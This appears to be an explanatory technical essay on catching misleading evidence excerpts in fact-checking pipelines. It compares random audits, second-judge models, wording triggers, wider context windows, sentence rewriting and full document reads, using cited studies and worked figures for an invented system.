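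Seo and colleagues manually reviewed only the examples where at least one of four language models disagreed with the original label. This saves a lot of work, but it misses any claim that the annotator and all four models wrongly accepted. Misleading excerpts are likely to produce that kind of agreement, so a test set for them needs a random sample of the claims that all of them accepted, with a person reading the full document for each one.

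## What can catch a confident false acceptance?

A system in use, like a test set, needs a random sample of the claims that its checks accepted. Reading the documents behind those claims measures the errors that the gate misses. Other remedies try to prevent these errors. According to the recall formula, they must make the local check reject more misleading excerpts or send more of them to a full read.

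### Random full reads

The system records every excerpt the gate accepts and picks some at random for audit. A person reads the full document behind each one and judges the claim. In the invented system, 300 of the 7,300 accepted excerpts (4.1%) are misleading, so a person who audited 300 accepted excerpts would find about 12 misleading ones. An operator who found exactly 12 would estimate a rate of 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 7%, or roughly 150 to 500 of the accepted excerpts.

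The range is wide, but the estimate is much better than one based on escalated excerpts alone. The full read caught 180 misleading excerpts, which alone would give an estimate of 1.8% of all excerpts. Adding the 292 implied by the audit raises the estimate to 4.7%, close to the true 5%.

A clean audit doesn't prove that the gate is safe. If *n* audits find no misleading excerpts, the 95% upper bound on their share is

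1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 / *n*

With 300 audits, the bound is about 1%, so as many as 73 of the 7,300 excerpts could still be misleading. If the full read caught 180 of the 200 misleading excerpts that reached it, recall could be as low as 180 / 273, or 66%.

An audit also corrects only the errors it samples. Finding 12 errors raises recall from 36% to 38.4%, because 300 random reads add little to the escalation term of the formula. At 20 units each, these reads would add about 9% to the system's computation, though paying the auditors would probably cost more than the extra computation. Using the full-read model as the auditor would save the auditors' time, but it would find only about 11 of the 12 errors and would never reveal errors it makes consistently.

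Audits are most useful when they continue after deployment. If a new search component doubled the share of accepted excerpts that were misleading, auditors would find about 25 misleading excerpts in the next 300 audits instead of 12.

### A second judge

A second model can help choose which accepted claims a person should check. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested this on answers to 160 questions about four European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers from memory. GPT-4.1 mini split them into claims and compared each claim with five guideline passages. GPT-5.4 then judged 300 of the claims GPT-4.1 mini had accepted, using the same prompt and passages, and gave a different verdict on 11.

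A doctor reviewed all 11 disputed claims and 89 of the others, chosen at random, without seeing the models' verdicts.

| Second judge's verdict | Claims | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 11 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |
| Not disputed | 289 | 89 | 2 | 2.2% |

Simply pooling the 100 reviews would give an error rate of 5%, which is too high because the sample contains every disputed claim but less than a third of the rest. Weighting the two groups by size gives 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

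Disputed claims were about 12 times as likely to be wrong, so they are worth a full read. But most of the errors were probably in the undisputed group because it was much larger. At that group's error rate, six or seven of its 289 claims would be wrong, compared with three of the 11 disputed claims. The judge therefore disputed only about a third of the wrong claims, though this estimate is based on just five errors. It had labelled one of the two undisputed errors "unverifiable", which the researchers counted as acceptance. Escalating claims with that label would catch more errors but require more full reads.

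The models agreed on 289 of the 300 claims, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a human label. Both read the same passages, so a passage that omitted a decisive restriction could mislead both. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so when checking a wrong claim it might have repeated the error that produced it. Elsewhere in the study, a manual audit found 235 cases in which GPT-4.1 mini had wrongly rejected a claim, and GPT-5.4 made the same mistake in 113 of them.

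The human labels are also limited because they came from one doctor, who judged whether each claim was clinically correct, not whether a particular document supported it. The five errors were small distortions of the guidelines, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The results therefore don't show how many misleading excerpts a second judge would dispute.

Masimov and colleagues suggest a simpler additional check that compares the numbers and the strength of recommendations in the claim with those in the evidence. They estimate that it would have caught four of the five errors. It wouldn't help in the drug example, where the claim and the excerpt both give 40%.

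A second check is more likely to make different errors if it reads different text. The researchers tried four ways of dividing and filtering the guidelines, using the same initial answers for each. Even the best missed 12 of the 59 confirmed errors, all of which at least one of the others caught. This suggests that changing the passages can be useful even without changing the model. (The full set of 59 contains only errors that at least one version flagged, so the four together catch all of them by definition.)

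If every disagreement triggers a full read, a second check increases escalation in the recall formula but also adds unnecessary reads. In the cardiology study, only about half of the flagged claims contradicted the guidelines. The system rewrote flagged claims and sometimes made correct ones wrong. Reading the full document would be a safer response to a disagreement.

### Triggers that don't depend on confidence

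A gate can also escalate an excerpt because of its wording or position, however confident the local check is. The table lists some possible triggers for the drug example.

| Trigger | Example | Does it need text beyond the excerpt? |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis | "The drug cut relapses … by 40%" | No, unless someone removed words without marking the gap |
| Unresolved reference | "This reduction reached 40%" | No |
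| Reported speech | "The manufacturer said the drug cut relapses by 40%" | Only if another sentence names the speaker |
| Condition | "If taken daily, the drug cut relapses by 40%" | Only if the condition is in another sentence |
| Contrast word just outside the excerpt | "However, older patients saw no benefit" | Yes |

The triggers that use only the excerpt still treat identical excerpts alike, even when only one is misleading. A trigger that also reads the neighbouring sentences can tell them apart. In report A, the next sentence uses the word "only" to limit the reduction to patients under 40, so a search for a list of words that signal a restriction would trigger a full read. In report B, the next sentence contains no such word. This search requires almost no computation if the system has stored the document, but it would miss a restriction that appears ten pages later or uses none of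 the listed words.

Research on rewriting sentences suggests roughly how often such triggers would fire. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked people to edit Wikipedia sentences to make sense on their own. Only about 30% needed no changes, so a rule that escalated every excerpt with missing context would send most excerpts to a full read. Software that replaces pronouns and shortened names with fuller ones changed 42% of the sentences. A trigger that fired on 42% of the invented system's accepted excerpts would add about 3,070 full reads, more than doubling the total.

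Connecting words such as "therefore" or "for instance" were a problem in only 3.5% of the sentences the researchers analysed by hand. Escalating these would add about 260 reads. But these figures come from Wikipedia sentences, not excerpts a search system chose to support claims, and they don't show how many misleading excerpts each trigger would catch. A trigger improves on choosing reads at random only if it fires more often on misleading excerpts than on sound ones.

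### Wider excerpts

Another remedy is to give the local check more surrounding text for every claim. If the added sentences contain the restriction, the check can reject the claim without a full read, which increases the rejection term of the formula.

Widening the excerpts can add fairly few tokens. In the earlier example, checking 1,000 excerpts of 50 tokens each and escalating 20% of them used 2.05 million tokens. Widening every excerpt to 15 sentences of 25 tokens each would add 325,000 tokens, or about 16%. The total would still be less than a quarter of the 10 million tokens needed to read every document.

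Zhan and colleagues tested chunks of 1 to 20 sentences on part of FEVER. Accuracy was lower with fewer than five sentences, apparently because the chunks separated pieces of evidence that belonged together. It levelled off at around 13 sentences, peaked at 94.3% with 15, and then fell slightly. Zhan and colleagues suggest that it fell because longer chunks add irrelevant text. They report only overall accuracy and F1 for each length, so it's unclear whether longer chunks reduced the number of wrong verdicts that the cheap model accepted with high confidence.

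Yu and colleagues tested wider windows on RAGTruth-Enhance. Overlap is the number of sentences that neighbouring windows share.

| Window, in sentences | Precision, overlap 5 | Precision, overlap 10 | Recall, overlap 5 | Recall, overlap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.679 | 0.636 | 0.907 | 0.895 |
| 25 | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| 35 | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.909 | 0.902 |

Increasing the window size from 15 to 25 sentences reduced false alarms but hardly changed recall. The number of windows may explain part of this, because smaller windows with more overlap give the local step more chances to find a contradiction that isn't there. The setting with the most windows, 15 sentences with an overlap of 10, had the lowest precision.

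A confident false acceptance is a missed error, so recall matters more here than precision. These results give little reason to expect wider windows to catch more misleading excerpts, but they are a weak test because every claim also received a full read, which could have corrected local errors at any window size. The smallest window was already 15 sentences, so the experiment did not test widening from one sentence to several.

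Whole documents may work even better for finding evidence. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), which describes a fact-checking competition entry, reports that retrieving ten whole documents covered the reference evidence better than retrieving sentences or short chunks. This is unsurprising, since ten documents contain much more text than ten sentences, and it doesn't show that a local check would use the extra text correctly.

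### Rewriting excerpts to stand alone

A system can instead add the missing context to the excerpt itself, which Choi and colleagues call decontextualization. A rewritten sentence is valid if readers can interpret it without any context and it keeps the literal meaning the original had when read after the preceding sentences. The edits replace pronouns, complete partial names, remove connecting words and add phrases that specify what a statement covers. For example, "their best result" in an article about Croatian football becomes the Croatian team's best result in the World Cup.

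Two experts judged 100 sentences that both people and the best model had edited. They found 67.5% of the model's versions correct and complete, compared with 78.5% of the human versions. The model tended to leave out necessary edits and rarely invented facts. It dates from 2021, so current models may do better. But the sentences came from Wikipedia, which the researchers chose because it is relatively easy. In a pilot study, they had found news and literary text harder. Within Wikipedia, medical and mathematical articles were harder than those on popular topics.

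Even a rewrite that fully meets this definition could mislead. The definition covers only the sentences before the excerpt, and the age restriction in the drug example comes in the sentence after it. The definition also preserves only the literal meaning, not what a reader would infer. Rewriting could even make the gate less effective. Removing "however" or replacing "this reduction" with "the 40% reduction in relapses" makes the excerpt clearer, but it also removes a clue that something is missing. The local check might then accept the excerpt with more confidence, which would lower the escalation term of the formula.

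A designer could extend the definition to include later restrictions. The rewriting model would then turn the excerpt into "The drug cut relapses by 40% in patients under 40", and the local check could reject the broader claim. The rewriting model has to read the surrounding text, but the system can do this once per document and reuse the result for every later claim. The rewriting model can also miss a restriction, so this approach replaces some of the local check's errors with the rewriting model's errors.

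Rewriting may also make restrictions easier to find. When *From Articles to Premises* (2026) tested it on evidence sentences from fact-checking articles, the share of relevant evidence among the top ten search results rose from 0.21 to 0.36. In the drug report, a search for the claim might miss "This reduction occurred only in patients under 40" because the sentence names neither the drug nor the relapses. A rewritten version would name both. But finding the restriction isn't enough if the system accepts a claim as soon as any one excerpt supports it.

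A rewritten excerpt is no longer an exact quotation, so the system should keep the original for users to see. Metropolitansky and Larson put inferred words in claims inside square brackets, which helps readers see which words the model added.

### Checking the evidence against the whole claim

Claims can lose context too. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) studied systems that split a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and search for evidence for each part. One document might support the "what" and another the "when", although the two describe different events. Each part then appears to be supported even though the whole claim is not.

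SIFT extracts exact passages for each part of a claim, then asks the model whether any passage supports or contradicts the complete claim. In tests of three models on four datasets, splitting the claim made the model less accurate than asking it for a verdict directly in 10 of the 12 pairings. Checking the whole claim afterwards recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy across those ten. The largest loss was on FEVER, where one model's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1% after splitting and recovered to 78.7% with SIFT.

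SIFT restores context missing from the claim, but a misleading excerpt is missing context from its source. The excerpt "The drug cut relapses by 40%" already supports the complete claim about the trial's patients, so comparing the two again would probably produce the same verdict. SIFT on its own therefore changes neither term of the recall formula. Dey and Collomosse separately label evidence that supports a claim locally but fails because of the surrounding context as an "undercutter", and they state that SIFT does not solve this. *MedSNIP* has a similar limit. In one set-up, the verifier also receives the question and the full answer, but only to work out what a statement refers to.

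Dey and Collomosse also measure how many "supported" verdicts cite text that entails the claim. This detects some poor evidence that accuracy does not. On one dataset, a Llama model was 67.4% accurate when asked directly, but its cited text entailed the claim in only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts. However, the measure checks only the cited text, so a misleading excerpt would pass.

A later stage of their system comes closer to addressing the problem. A small entailment model compares the claim with every three-sentence window of the retrieved documents, and a strong contradiction can overturn certain "supported" verdicts unless the strongest entailment score is at least 0.9. A misleading excerpt would often score that high, so the exception could leave in place the errors that a designer wants to catch.

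On one dataset with a small Qwen model, 206 verdicts met the conditions for being overturned, but this exception protected 91 of them. Dey and Collomosse don't report how many of the 91 were wrong. A designer concerned about misleading excerpts could send such cases to a full read instead of protecting them, which would increase the escalation term.

### Training on document labels

The local check can learn which kinds of excerpt tend to mislead if its training labels record whether the full document supports the claim. Suppose 1,000 of a system's accepted excerpts are headline results from trial summaries, and 200 of them are misleading. A check trained on whether the excerpt alone entails the claim might accept all 1,000 with 0.97 confidence. A check trained on document labels could learn to give them 0.80 confidence, so a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would send all 1,000 for a full read.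 If the full read caught 90% of the misleading excerpts, it would find 180, or one for every five or six documents read. Random reads of accepted excerpts in the invented system find one for every 27.

Training would mainly raise the escalation term, though it could also raise the rejection term for types of excerpt that mislead more than half the time. Training can't separate the 200 misleading headline results from the 800 sound ones if nothing in their wording distinguishes them.

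The main drawback is the labelling work. If 5% of excerpts mislead, someone would have to read about 10,000 documents to find 500 misleading examples. Random audits could supply some labels, but 300 audits would add only about 12 misleading examples. The designer also can't use the same audits both to train the check and to measure its error rate. A model could label the documents much faster, but the local check would then learn that model's mistakes.

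### Always reading for high-stakes claims

A system can skip the gate for claims where a false acceptance would do serious harm, such as claims about drug doses. It then reads the full context of every excerpt for those claims, so the escalation term is 1, the rejection term is 0, and recall equals that of the full read.

Suppose a tenth of the invented system's excerpts belong to this group and are otherwise typical. The local check would have accepted 730 of them, including 30 misleading ones. Reading those 730 documents adds about 23% to the system's total cost. Recall rises from 36% to 90% within the group, but only to about 41% across all excerpts.

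An audit can help us decide which claims belong in the group. If 4% of accepted excerpts are misleading and a full read catches 90% of those, each additional read prevents 0.036 false acceptances on average. Reading is then worthwhile if preventing one false acceptance is worth more than about 28 full reads. Because the audit's estimates are uncertain, this figure could be anywhere from about 16 to 53. The true break-even point is also somewhat higher, because full reads wrongly reject some sound claims.

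The cardiology study suggests some types of claim to include. Of its 59 confirmed errors, 25 involved numerical thresholds and 14 involved the strength or logic of a recommendation. Another six applied a correct statement to the wrong population, as in the drug example.

The system also has to recognise these claims. If it recognises only 80% of them and the rest go through the ordinary gate, recall on these claims falls from 90% to about 79%.
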